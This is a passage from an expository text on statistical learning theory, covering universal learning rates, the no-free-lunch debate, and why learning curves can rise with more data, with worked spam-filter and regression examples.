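A game between a learner and an adversary determines which rate a class has. In each round, the adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the true label. The adversary can contradict every prediction as long as some rule in H fits all the labels revealed so far. If the learner has a strategy that guarantees only finitely many mistakes, the class has an exponential rate. For thresholds on whole numbers, the learner can predict that every number is below the threshold until it makes a mistake, after which only finitely many thresholds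 remain. For thresholds on real numbers, the adversary can always name a point between the two closest points with opposite labels, so it can contradict the learner forever. A class where the adversary can do this has an infinite Littlestone tree.

Bousquet and colleagues turn a winning strategy into a learner by running it on several batches of random examples. For a fixed distribution D, there is a batch size at which the strategy produces a perfect rule more than, say, three-quarters of the time. A majority vote of the resulting rules then fails only if at least half of them are imperfect, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of batches. The right batch size depends on D, so the learner has to choose it from the data.

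When the adversary can win this game, a second game determines whether the rate is 1/n or arbitrarily slow. In round k the adversary names k inputs, and the learner must name one combination of labels for them that will not occur. If the learner can guarantee that it fails only finitely often, the class eventually behaves like a class of finite VC dimension, and the rate is 1/n. Otherwise no rate is guaranteed.

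These results also show that ERM can be a poor choice, even though every ERM rule learns every learnable class in the PAC model. Suppose that domain i has 2^i addresses and each rule flags at least half the addresses in one domain. If all mail is legitimate, a filter that passes everything until it sees spam makes no errors. An ERM learner has to return one of these rules, and Bousquet and colleagues construct a distribution on which its error falls arbitrarily slowly.

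In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) drop the assumption that H contains a perfect rule. They find four possible rates at which the excess error over the best rule in H falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. If H is finite, the excess falls exponentially. If H is infinite and the adversary cannot win the first game, the excess can fall at any rate slower than exponential. If the adversary can win only the first game, the excess falls faster than 1/√n, though possibly only slightly faster. For all other classes, the excess can fall arbitrarily slowly.

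The finite case is the easiest to follow. Suppose the second-best conjunction in the ten-question filter is five percentage points worse than the best. By the same argument as in the agnostic PAC proof, ERM fails to pick the best rule with probability at most 2 × 59,050 × e^(−0.00125n). This bound is about 5% at 11,700 messages and about two in 100 million at twice that number. The same doubling lowers the PAC limit on excess error only from 5 points to 3.5, because that limit has to allow for rules of nearly equal quality.

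Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found the same rates for ERM in the agnostic setting, except the nearly exponential one. So for thresholds on whole numbers with noisy labels, ERM's guaranteed rate is only slightly better than 1/√n, while the best learner's rate is nearly exponential. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) examines whether a single learner can achieve both the best universal rate and the best worst-case rate when predicting numbers under the squared loss. It also reports that infinitely many rates are possible under the absolute loss, so the short list of rates does not apply to every problem.

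A universal rate describes the shape of a learning curve but doesn't give a required sample size, because the constants C and c depend on the unknown distribution D. In the mail-domain example, the exponential drop in error begins to help only after the learner has seen roughly as many messages as the domain has addresses.

### Does learning need assumptions?

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that learning from data is impossible without assumptions. The argument runs as follows:

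1. A learning algorithm is a fixed function from training sets to rules.
2. For every such function, there is a problem on which it does badly and another algorithm does well.
3. The training set alone doesn't show whether the problem at hand is one of these.
4. So any reason to expect a low error in advance must include an assumption about the problem.

The theorem proves that every algorithm has a problem on which it fails. The claim about the training set follows from the coin-flip construction, in which many labellings fit the sample equally well but differ elsewhere. The conclusion is about what to expect before testing, since fresh examples can show afterwards that a learner did well, as long as they come from the same D as future cases.

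Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, question the description of learning algorithms as functions of the data alone. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) takes both the data and a class H, and the PAC guarantee is a reason to use it whatever H the designer supplies. This is why ERM is a better method than picking the rule with the highest training error, even though each does better on some problems. The designer makes an assumption about the problem by choosing H. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, adds that this justification for ERM is always relative to H, and that no theorem shows a particular H to be good in general.

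The PAC guarantee compares the learner only with the best rule in H, whose error may be very high. If a coin flip decides the label for each of the 1,024 sets of answers, and all the sets are equally common, the best conjunction is almost certainly wrong on more than 40% of the mail. ERM trained on 11,700 messages will very probably come within five percentage points of the best conjunction's error. The designer can expect a low error only by assuming that H contains a good rule.

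David Wolpert made a stronger claim in the 1990s, that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every guessing strategy makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. If all histories are equally likely, every strategy has an expected error rate of one half.

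This result depends on weighting every history equally, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers an algorithm must justify a different weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must justify his own. I find their answer convincing, and the argument above does not need the averages, since it uses only the fact that every algorithm does badly on at least one problem. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), gives a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it faces.

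### The objection that real problems are simple

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, object that real problems do not resemble coin flips. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all random labellings are incompressible. For a list of 10,000 coin flips, the probability that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the list can reproduce it is at most about one in 500,000. A small model that predicted such labels much better than chance could be used to compress them, so such a model almost never exists.

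Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to encode the labels of real image and tabular datasets in far fewer bits than random labels would need. They also turned tables, such as records for predicting airline delays, into images by making each column a pixel, and networks designed for photographs still predicted well on them. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even untrained GPT-2 networks gave higher probability to simple sequences.

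This evidence undermines the use of Wolpert's averages as a guide to practice and the common inference that every field needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even choosing among 100 million models by comparing their errors on 20,000 held-out examples would overfit by less than 3.4 percentage points. But this procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too, and it works only if one of the candidates suits the problem.

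Even with evidence that real problems are simple, a class of infinite VC dimension has no sample size that is enough for every distribution D, however rare the bad distributions are in practice. A learner also still needs an assumption, and "real problems are simple" is one. Past problems support it well, but applying it to the next problem is the kind of inference that David Hume questioned in the 18th century.

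VC theory can't supply the missing notion of simplicity either, because it measures how varied the rules in a class are, not how simple each one is. Sutherland notes that the VC dimension stays the same if we pick any fixed labelling, however complicated, and flip every rule's prediction wherever that labelling is 1.

A learner's assumption about the problem need not exclude any rule. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends a large class of rules combined with a preference for simple ones. In the paper's example, a learner fits a curve using powers of x up to the 15th, with larger penalties on higher powers. On three test problems, at every sample size, it did at least as well as a learner limited to the second power and one with no penalty. Such a learner can still find the true rule if it is complicated, but it needs more data.

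A simple problem can also be infeasible to learn. In the 128-bit cipher example, a short program can generate the labels, but no known efficient learner can predict them.

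## Why one more example can raise the expected error

A learner is risk monotone if one more example never raises its expected error, whatever the distribution D. A weaker form of this property allows rises below some sample size N, as long as N is the same for every D. Loog and colleagues found that several standard learners fail even the weaker form. They judged each learner by the same loss it minimises in training, which ought to make the test easier to pass.

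### A majority vote between two rules

The smallest example has only two rules, "always 0" and "always 1". Suppose each label is 1 with probability 0.9, so "always 1" is wrong 10% of the time and "always 0" is wrong 90% of the time. ERM returns the rule that agrees with more of the training labels, and we assume it returns "always 0" when there is a tie. If it returns "always 0" with probability P, its expected error is 0.1 + 0.8P.

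With one example, ERM returns "always 0" only if that label is 0, so P = 0.1 and the expected error is 18%. With two examples, it returns "always 0" unless both labels are 1, so P = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the expected error rises to 25.2%. With three examples, it returns "always 0" only if at least two labels are 0, so P = 3 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.028 and the expected error falls to 12.2%.

| Examples | Chance of returning "always 0" | Expected error, ties go to "always 0" | Expected error, coin flip for ties | Upper limit |
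|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 25.2% | 18.0% | 52.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 37.1% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 34.8% |

The last column is a distribution-free, PAC-style bound. If the errors of the two rules differ by g, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the vote picks the worse one by e^(−ng²/2). The expected excess error is therefore at most g·e^(−ng²/2), which never exceeds 0.61/√n for any g. Adding the 10% error of the best rule gives the bound in the table. This bound falls with every example, and the actual error stays well below it, but the actual error still rises at every even sample size.

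The expected error rises because of ties. An odd number of examples always gives a clear winner, so the next label can change the result only by creating a tie. If "always 1" was one vote ahead and the new label is 0, the tie goes to "always 0", the worse rule. If "always 0" was one vote ahead and the new label is 1, the tie leaves "always 0" in place. The extra example can therefore make the chosen rule worse but never better, so the expected error rises at every even sample size, though by less as the sample grows.

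A fair coin for ties removes them. The two ways of reaching a tie are equally likely, because both end with the same number of ones and zeros. The coin changes the result in half of the cases of each kind, so the switches to the worse rule and to the better rule cancel exactly. The even example then has no effect on the expected error, and the odd ones lower it. Pestov gives a formula for the drop between one odd sample size and the next. If n = 2k + 1 and each label is 1 with probability p, the drop is

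C(n, k) · (2p − 1)² · (p(1 − p))^(k+1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n examples. This is never negative. For p = 0.9 it gives 5.8 percentage points from one example to three and 1.6 points from three to five.

### PAC learnability does not imply monotonicity

*Understanding Machine Learning* claims that if a class contains a perfect rule, the error must start to fall once the sample is larger than the VC dimension. The class with two rules has VC dimension 1, and its error rises at two examples, but neither rule is perfect, so testing the claim requires a different class.

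Suppose that all mail is legitimate. The class has three rules: flag mail from airlines, which is 1% of all mail; flag mail from banks, which is 10%; and flag nothing. When several rules fit the sample equally well, ERM returns the one listed first. The last rule makes no errors, and the VC dimension is again 1, because three rules cannot produce all four labellings of two messages. Until the sample contains an airline message, ERM returns the airline rule, which is wrong 1% of the time. Once it contains an airline message but still no bank message, ERM returns the bank rule, which is wrong 10% of the time. The expected error rises from 1.09% with one message to 1.29% with seven, then falls to 0.37% with 100.

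The vote with ties going to "always 0" is also a counterexample to the claim in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* that deterministic ERM learners are monotone on PAC-learnable classes. The paper's proof concerns only the bound. It starts from the standard result that ERM's excess error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − 2|H|e^(−mε²/2) after m examples, then treats this lower limit as the exact probability, which produces a distribution of hypothetical errors. That distribution shifts towards lower errors as m grows, just as the last column of the table falls.

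The paper relies on experiments to connect its bound to real errors. They cover learning conjunctions, learning thresholds and telling two species of iris apart, and each used 1,000 trained models at each of 50 sample sizes. For conjunctions, the average error fell in 96% of the steps from one sample size to the next. But regardless of the bound, that learner's expected error can't rise, because it only deletes requirements that the true rule lacks. Each further example either leaves its rule unchanged or brings it closer to the true one, so the few measured rises must be sampling noise. The threshold learner's expected error can't rise either, since new examples can only move its threshold towards the true one.

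Whether a class is PAC learnable and whether a learner for it is monotone are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| Class | A monotone learner | A learner that is not monotone |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learnable: "always 0" and "always 1" | ERM with a coin flip for ties | ERM with ties going to "always 0" |
| Not PAC learnable: all rules on an infinite set of inputs | *Memorize* with coin flips | Nearest neighbour |

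*Memorize*, the filter that stores old messages, needs a small change to belong in the table. Loog and colleagues report that it is monotone. This holds if identical messages always have the same label, because the filter then labels every stored message correctly, but it fails when labels are noisy. Suppose that each of 1,000 equally common messages is spam with probability 0.1 and the default label is "not spam". The filter is wrong 10% of the time on a message it has never stored, but 18% of the time on one it has stored once, by the same calculation as for the vote, so the first examples raise its error. If the filter instead flips a coin for new messages and for ties, its error on a message starts at 50% and never rises as copies accumulate, so it is monotone for every distribution.

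The nearest-neighbour rule in the last cell gives each message the label of the most similar stored message. Suppose a filter counts ten words. Spam makes up 10% of all mail and contains none of them. The rest is split equally among ten kinds of legitimate mail, each containing a different one of the words once. Each legitimate kind is closer to spam, at distance 1, than to the other legitimate kinds, at distance √2. With one stored message, the filter gives every message the same label, and its expected error is 18%. With two, the expected error rises to 23.6%, because the filter may store one legitimate message and one spam message, and it then flags nine of the ten legitimate kinds as spam.

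### A rare example that drags the fit

The same problem also occurs without ties or discrete votes, as when least-squares regression predicts a number with a line through the origin, y = hx. The method chooses the slope h that minimises the sum of squared errors on the training set. Loog and colleagues consider a distribution with only two points, both with y = 1. The common point has x = 0.1, and the rare point, which appears with probability 0.00001, has x = 1.

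If the training set contains only the common point, the learner returns the slope 10, which fits that point perfectly but predicts 10 instead of 1 at the rare point. The squared error there is 81, but the rare point has probability 0.00001, so the risk is only 81 × 0.00001 = 0.00081. The best possible slope has almost the same risk.

If the rare point is in the sample, it pulls the line away from the common one. The slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², so each example is weighted by x², and one rare point counts as much as 100 common ones. With one rare and nine common points, the slope drops from 10 to about 1.7, and the prediction at the common point is 0.17 instead of 1.

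| Examples | Chance that the rare point appears | Squared error at the common point if the rare one appears once | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.81 | 0.00082 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.68 | 0.00088 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.00101 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.0067 | 0.00088 |

A larger sample is more likely to contain the rare point, but it also has more common points to limit how far the rare point moves the line. Up to about 100 examples, the first effect is stronger. The learner's excess risk over the best slope is about 23 times as high with 100 examples as with one.

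The proofs compare how much an extra example raises the chance of drawing the rare point with how much it reduces the damage that point does. Going from n to n + 1 examples multiplies the chance by about (n+1)/n, so the damage from one rare point must shrink to n/(n+1) of its previous size or less to keep the expected risk from rising. At n = 10, the chance rises by about 10% but the damage shrinks by only 1.8%, so the expected risk rises.

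The peak is at about 100 examples because the common point has x = 0.1. If the common point has x = b, the risk peaks at about 1/b² examples, which is a million for b = 0.001. So for any N, there is a distribution for which the expected risk rises at some sample size larger than N. Loog and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 2 for linear rules without an intercept that minimise the squared loss, the absolute loss or the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. The theorem requires that inputs can lie arbitrarily close to zero and that the output is not always zero. On each of these two-point distributions, the squared loss eventually falls again.

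With the absolute loss, the curve can rise repeatedly on a single distribution. If the data consist of the same two points but the rare one has probability 0.1, the learner returns the slope 1 when rare points make up at least 1/11 of the sample, and 10 otherwise. The slope 1 is slightly better, with a risk of 0.81 against 0.90. With 11 examples, the learner needs only one rare point to choose the slope 1. With 12 it needs two, which is about half as likely, so the expected risk rises from 0.838 to 0.869. The expected risk rises again each time the sample size passes a multiple of 11, however large the sample.

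These rises differ from peaking, which occurs where the number of examples is close to the number of parameters, and from dipping, which requires a mismatch between the loss used in training and the loss used for evaluation. The learner here has one parameter and is evaluated on its own training loss. Loog and colleagues also computed an example with three points and an intercept in which the risk still rises, though they have no general proof for learners with an intercept.

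Regularisation, which penalises large slopes, can make a monotone learner non-monotone. Suppose the rare point has probability 0.01. The expected risk of plain least squares then falls steadily with more data, from 0.81 with one example towards 0.40, the risk of the best slope (about 5.5). Now suppose we add a penalty of 0.01h²/n to the average training error. With one common point the penalised slope is 5, close to the best slope, and the expected risk is only 0.41. As the sample grows, the penalty fades and the slope moves towards 10 in samples without a rare point. By 20 examples the expected risk has risen to about 0.70, though plain least squares has a higher risk of 0.77 at that sample size. The penalty therefore lowers the risk but destroys monotonicity. Viering and Loog report that tuning the strength of the penalty optimally can restore monotonicity in some settings.

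Some ERM learners are monotone for every distribution. If the task is to predict a number without any inputs, ERM under the squared loss returns the average of the training values. Its expected risk is σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² is the variance of the values, so it always falls as n grows. Rare values don't reverse this, because the effect of one value on the average is proportional to 1/n and its effect on the squared error is proportional to 1/n², which shrinks faster than the chance of drawing a rare value grows.

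Estimating a variance is harder. Loog and colleagues prove that fitting the variance of a normal distribution with a known mean is not even weakly monotone if the data can come from other distributions. They left open whether the rises disappear when the data really are normal. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, proved that they do. Their measure of error is the excess log loss, which is how much less probability, on a logarithmic scale, the fitted distribution gives to a new value than the true one does on average. For n of at least 3 it equals

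½(ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2) + n/(n−2) − 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The formula gives about 0.82 at n = 3, 0.36 at n = 4 and 0.23 at n = 5. Each example helps, and each helps less than the one before. The same holds for normal vectors with unknown covariances and means. Variants of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs, and the human authors chose the questions and checked the answers. The result depends on the model being correct, an assumption that PAC theory avoids.

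### Keeping the old model unless the new one is better

An obvious fix is to test each new model against the old one. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) proposes a wrapper algorithm that does this for any learner as data arrive in batches. The wrapper sets aside part of each batch for validation, trains a new model on the rest plus all earlier data, and compares it with the best model so far on the validation part. It returns the new model only if it does better. Either way, it then adds the validation examples to the training data.

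Small validation sets give noisy error estimates, so a more careful version requires the new model to be better by a statistically significant margin. If the probability of wrongly accepting a new model is at most α in each round, the probability that the true error never rises over n rounds is at least (1 − α)^n. With α = 0.05 and 40 rounds, this lower bound is only about 13%. Raising it to 95% would require an α of about 0.0013.

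In practice the test made far fewer mistakes than the guarantee allows. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a linear classifier retrained on all the data got worse in 27% of the rounds, while the wrapper with the test got worse in less than 1%. Their average errors over the whole run were 42% and 41%. Viering and colleagues also tuned a classifier's regularisation strength on validation data. That classifier got worse in 45% of the rounds, but its average error was much lower, at 35%.

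The careful wrapper can also reject better models. Its test uses only the examples that exactly one of the two models labels correctly. With 20 validation examples and α = 0.05, the new model has to label at least five more correctly than the old one, so a model that is better by a few percentage points will rarely pass. If the batches never grow, the wrapper may keep an old model forever, and it loses the consistency of the learner it surrounds.

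Mhammedi (2020), in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, uses a similar comparison with a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. At a confidence level the user chooses, the true risk never rises after a certain sample size. The proof covers any bounded loss and some data that are not independent. However, the excess risk can be up to about three times that of the original learner, plus a smaller term, and the method may have to train the learner up to n times.

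That guarantee holds with high probability, but risk monotonicity concerns the expected risk. The original paper also claimed monotonicity in expectation, but Olivier Bousquet and his collaborators found a mistake in the proof. The corrected theorem allows the expected risk to rise by up to 1/t^b at sample size t, where the user chooses b ≥ 1. For b = 2, the rises after the thousandth example add up to at most 0.1 percentage points, which is close enough to monotone for most purposes.

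Comparing the old rule with the new one is not enough to remove the remaining rises in expected error, because a learner that tests them on finitely many examples will sometimes choose the worse rule. Suppose the old rule has a true error of 10% and the new one 12%. If the learner switches to the new rule 1% of the time, the expected error is 10.02%. The learner can avoid any increase only by never switching, and then it can't improve.

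### Making any classifier monotone

Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi conjectured in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996) that no universally consistent learner is risk monotone. Pestov refuted this in 2021 with a learner that divides the possible inputs into cells and labels each cell by a majority vote of the examples in it. If the cells are fixed, the expected error never rises, but a consistent learner has to split them into ever smaller ones, and a split can raise the expected error.

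Suppose the filter treats all mail as one cell, 5% of the mail is spam, and three messages vote. The expected error is 5.7%. The filter then splits the cell into two equally common halves, one with 10% spam and the other with none, and three messages vote in each. The error is 12.2% in the half with spam, as in the table for three votes, and zero in the other. The overall error therefore rises to 6.1%, even though there are twice as many voters. Pestov's rule avoids this by splitting a cell only after a separate test sample contains enough of both labels in that cell. Each step needs a much larger sample than the last, and he concedes that the rule is too slow for practical use.

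In *Monotone Learning*, Bousquet and colleagues found a method that turns any classifier into a monotone one without looking inside it. For example, with two labels and a sample of 2,389 messages, the method cuts the sample into blocks of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 messages and a last block of 1,024.

1. **Growing prefixes.** The method trains the original learner on the first 1, 5, 21, 85 and 341 messages. Each training run produces a candidate rule.
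2. **Cautious switching.** It tests each candidate against the current rule on the next block, which neither rule has used. It switches only if the candidate's error is lower by a set margin, about 17 percentage points on a block of 1,024. For this comparison, each rule gets credit for the better of itself and its opposite, the rule with every label flipped.
3. **Symmetrising.** On the last block, it chooses between the current rule and its opposite, whichever makes fewer mistakes, and flips a coin for ties. This is the vote between two rules again, which is monotone with a fair coin. The expected error after this step is never above 50%.
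4. **Added noise.** With a small probability, 1/(2√n) for a last block of n messages, it ignores that choice and picks the rule or its opposite by a coin flip.

The learner adds noise deliberately, so that reducing it as the data grows offsets the expected harm from an occasional wrong switch. Suppose the current rule has an error of 10% after symmetrising. When the last block grows from 256 to 1,024 messages, the noise probability falls from 1/32 to 1/64. A coin flip has an error of 50%, 40 points worse than the rule, so the reduction in noise lowers the expected error by 40/64, or about 0.6 points. The margin in the switching step keeps the probability of a wrong switch at or below 1/64, and such a switch adds at most 40 points because symmetrising caps the new rule's error at 50%. Wrong switches therefore raise the expected error by no more than the reduction in noise lowers it.

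Between these sample sizes, the method ignores the extra messages, and the learning curve stays flat. The result for two labels extends to any finite number of labels. For every learner A, the monotone learner M satisfies

E[error of M after m examples] ≤ E[error of A after m′ examples] + O(√(log m / m)),

for some m′ between m/30 − 1 and m. This holds for every distribution. If A is ERM on a PAC-learnable class, M is a monotone PAC learner for that class. If A is universally consistent, so is M, which gives another refutation of the 1996 conjecture.

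Because of the factor of 30, the guarantee for three million messages may compare M only with what A achieves on 100,000. In the example with 2,389 messages, the last candidate has learned from 341 of them, and it remains the last candidate until the sample reaches 9,557. The margins are also very strict for small samples. On blocks of up to 64 messages, the required margin exceeds 50 points. No candidate can achieve that, because either the current rule or its opposite is wrong at most half the time. With fewer than 597 messages, the method can therefore only return the rule it started with, the opposite of that rule, or a coin flip between them. Bousquet and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, so a better analysis might reduce the factor of 30.

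The theorem also doesn't guarantee that more data will help. A flat curve counts as monotone, and no learner could improve strictly on every distribution, since on some its first rule is already the best. The theorem concerns the average over training sets, so a provider who collects data once can still end up with a worse filter after buying more messages. For this reason, Viering and colleagues prefer to study single runs.

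The method works only for the zero-one loss, because symmetrising requires that exactly one of a rule and its opposite labels each example correctly. There is no equivalent for predicting numbers, so the method doesn't repair the least-squares example. Bousquet and colleagues leave open which other losses allow a similar construction.

They also leave open whether a monotone learner can be as fast as the best learner. In the agnostic case, the added term, of order √(log m / m), is worse than the optimal PAC rate only by a logarithmic factor. When the class contains a perfect rule, the best error falls in proportion to 1/m, so the added term is much larger. The gap is wider still for classes whose error can fall exponentially on every fixed distribution. It is also unknown whether every learnable class has a monotone ERM learner, as the two-rule class does when a coin flip breaks ties.

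## Learning curves that get worse in practice

Loog and colleagues chose their distributions to make the error rise, so their results don't establish how often it rises for ordinary learners on ordinary data. Later measurements show that it happens regularly, mostly in one of two patterns. In peaking, the error climbs to a maximum and then falls again as the sample grows. In dipping, the error rises and never returns to its earlier minimum, so the learner does best with a limited sample.

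### Peaking near n = d

Least squares has a peak that we can calculate exactly. Suppose each example has d features, all independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². The learner picks the weights with the lowest squared error on the n training examples. With fewer examples than features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the sample perfectly, and the learner takes the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, also reaches this set if all the weights start at zero.

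Let S be the sum of the squared true weights. The expected excess error over the true weights is

- S(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n − 1) for n < d − 1,
- σ²·d/(n − d − 1) for n > d + 1.

According to *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026), Breiman and Freedman derived the risk for sample sizes larger than d. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) analysed the risk curve for sample sizes above and below d and showed that it peaks where the sample size is close to d.

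The term S(1 − n/d) comes from directions in the space of features that no example has covered yet. Each new example covers one more direction, so this term falls steadily and reaches zero at n = d. The other term comes from the noise in the labels, and it grows without limit as n approaches d from either side. With 100 features, S = 1 and σ² = 1, the numbers are:

| Examples | Uncovered directions | Noise | Excess error, least squares | Excess error, tuned ridge |
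|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The last column is for a remedy described below. At 99, 100 and 101 examples, the expected excess error of least squares is infinite, because a few very unlucky samples dominate the average. A rule that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1, so least squares needs more than 201 examples to beat it. With 110 examples, least squares would have a lower expected excess error if 60 of them were thrown away.

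With less noise, the error falls first and then rises. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses 1,000 features and a noise variance of 0.01. By the formulas above, the excess error falls to 0.19 at about 900 examples, rises towards the peak at 1,000, and does not return to 0.19 until about 1,054.

### Why the noise grows

An example with two features shows the mechanism. The first training example has the features (1, 0) and a correct label, so the learner gets the first weight right and leaves the second at zero. The second example has the features (1, 0.1), and noise has made its label 0.5 too high. To fit both labels exactly, the learner has to attribute the extra 0.5 to the second feature, which is only 0.1. The second weight is therefore off by 5, and the excess error is at least 25. The third example has the features (0, 1) and a correct label. The learner can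 no longer fit all the labels exactly, and the best fit leaves the weights off by about 0.25 and 0.02, for an excess error of 0.06.

The second example hurt performance because it was nearly a repeat of the first. Only a small part of it lay in a new direction, so the learner had to estimate the weight in that direction from a very weak signal. With many features, this happens whenever the number of examples n is close to the number of features d. Nakkiran shows that after n examples, the part of the next one that lies outside the directions already covered has an average squared length of d − n. With 100 features, an example has an average squared length of 100, of which half is in new directions after 50 examples and only 1% after 99.

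Far below the peak, each new example adds a strong signal in a new direction. The noise averages out far above the peak because every direction has had many examples. In the 100-feature case, the 91st example lowers the first term by 0.01 and raises the noise term by almost 1.4.

*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) models a learner that has either mastered each situation or not. If the learner never forgets, its performance can only improve. But the model leaves out generalisation, without which the peak could not occur. Least squares uses the same weights for all inputs, so distorting a weight to fit one noisy example worsens its predictions on others.

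The error of a classifier fitted by least squares to labels of +1 and −1 also often peaks at n = d. This doesn't contradict the PAC guarantee, because at that point the sample is still smaller than the VC dimension, and the agnostic bound is too high to rule out any error rate.

F. Vallet and colleagues reported the effect for that classifier in 1989, about 30 years before Belkin and others introduced the term "double descent". They used the term for a different plot, of error against model size with the sample size fixed. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points out that the same peak can appear in both plots because it depends on the sample size relative to the model's complexity. Researchers now call the peak in a learning curve sample-wise double descent.

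### How tuned regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with the best λ, adding an example to a sample of this kind never makes ridge regression worse in expectation. The best value is λ = dσ²/S, which is 100 in our example and does not depend on n.

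The proof looks at how strongly the sample covers each direction. For a given sample there are d perpendicular directions, each with a strength s, which is the sum over all examples of the squared component in that direction. A direction that no example has covered has strength zero. If we list the strengths in order of size, another example never lowers any of them. The expected excess error of tuned ridge is the average, over samples, of the sum of

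σ²/(s + dσ²/S)

over the d directions. Each term shrinks as s grows, so the total can't rise.

For plain least squares, a direction contributes S/d to the excess error if its strength s is zero and σ²/s otherwise. In our example, an uncovered direction contributes 0.01. If the next training example gives that direction a strength of 0.01, its contribution jumps to 100. Under tuned ridge, the contribution instead falls very slightly below 0.01, because the penalty keeps the weight near zero until the data provide enough signal to estimate it. The last column of the table above shows the result, which I calculated from the formula in the limit of many features.

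The theorem holds for all true weights, every d, n and noise level, and any λ above the best one. But it assumes independent normal features of equal variance and a label that is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The two-point distributions of Loog and colleagues violate both assumptions, and on them a penalty could make a monotone learner non-monotone. Nakkiran and colleagues also construct a distribution, with non-normal inputs and noise that depends on the input, on which the curve is non-monotone even with the best λ at each sample size. For normal features of unequal variance, they prove monotonicity for a penalty that accounts for the features' variances and correlations, which a designer could estimate from unlabelled examples.

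In practice nobody knows σ² or S, so the designer has to choose λ by testing on held-out data. Viering and Loog warn that performance near the peak is very sensitive to this choice. They also describe cruder remedies, such as leaving out some training examples or adding noisy copies of them, both of which move n away from d.

### Dipping

Peaking is temporary and can occur even when the class contains the right rule, whereas dipping is permanent. Loog and Viering name two conditions for dipping: the class does not fit the problem, and the learner minimises a different loss from the one used to judge it. The second condition is very common. Minimising the number of mistakes is often computationally hard, so most classifiers minimise a smoother loss instead, such as the squared error.

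Suppose a shop approves or refuses payments based on their amount. Legitimate payments, labeled +1, are all for $1 and make up 99% of the total. Fraudulent payments, labeled −1, are all for $1,000 and make up the other 1%. Each rule multiplies the amount by a single weight h and approves the payment if the result is positive. All amounts are positive, so every rule either approves everything or refuses everything. The best rule approves everything and is wrong 1% of the time.

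The learner picks h by least squares. If the sample contains no fraud, h = 1 and the rule approves every payment. Now suppose the sample contains 99 legitimate payments and one fraud. With h = 1, the prediction for the fraud would be 1,000 instead of −1, an enormous squared error. The best fit is h = −0.0009, which predicts −0.9 for the fraud and −0.0009 for each legitimate payment. Its squared error is close to that of h = 0, but because h is negative, the shop refuses every payment and is wrong 99% of the time.

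A single fraud is enough to cause this in any sample of up to 1,000 payments, so the expected error rises from 2.0% with one example to 10.4% with ten, 63.1% with 100 and 99.0% with 1,000. It stays there for larger samples, which almost always contain far more than the one fraud per 1,000 legitimate payments needed to make h negative. Viering and Loog cite a more general construction in which every linear classifier that minimises a convex stand-in loss converges to the worst possible rule, with an error close to 100%.

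Removing either condition fixes the problem. If the rule also has an adjustable constant, so that it predicts hx + c, least squares fits both kinds of payment perfectly as soon as the sample contains one of each. If the learner minimises the number of mistakes instead of the squared error, it approves everything unless at least half the sample is fraudulent. The PAC guarantee for ERM doesn't cover a learner that minimises a different loss from the one used to judge it.

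Other stand-ins for the true objective can have the same effect. Viering and Loog trained C4.5, a program that builds decision trees by choosing the best single split at each step, on data where the label was the parity of all the features. The test error rose as the training set grew. With a parity label, splitting on one feature doesn't help until the tree has split on all the others.

### How often it happens on real data

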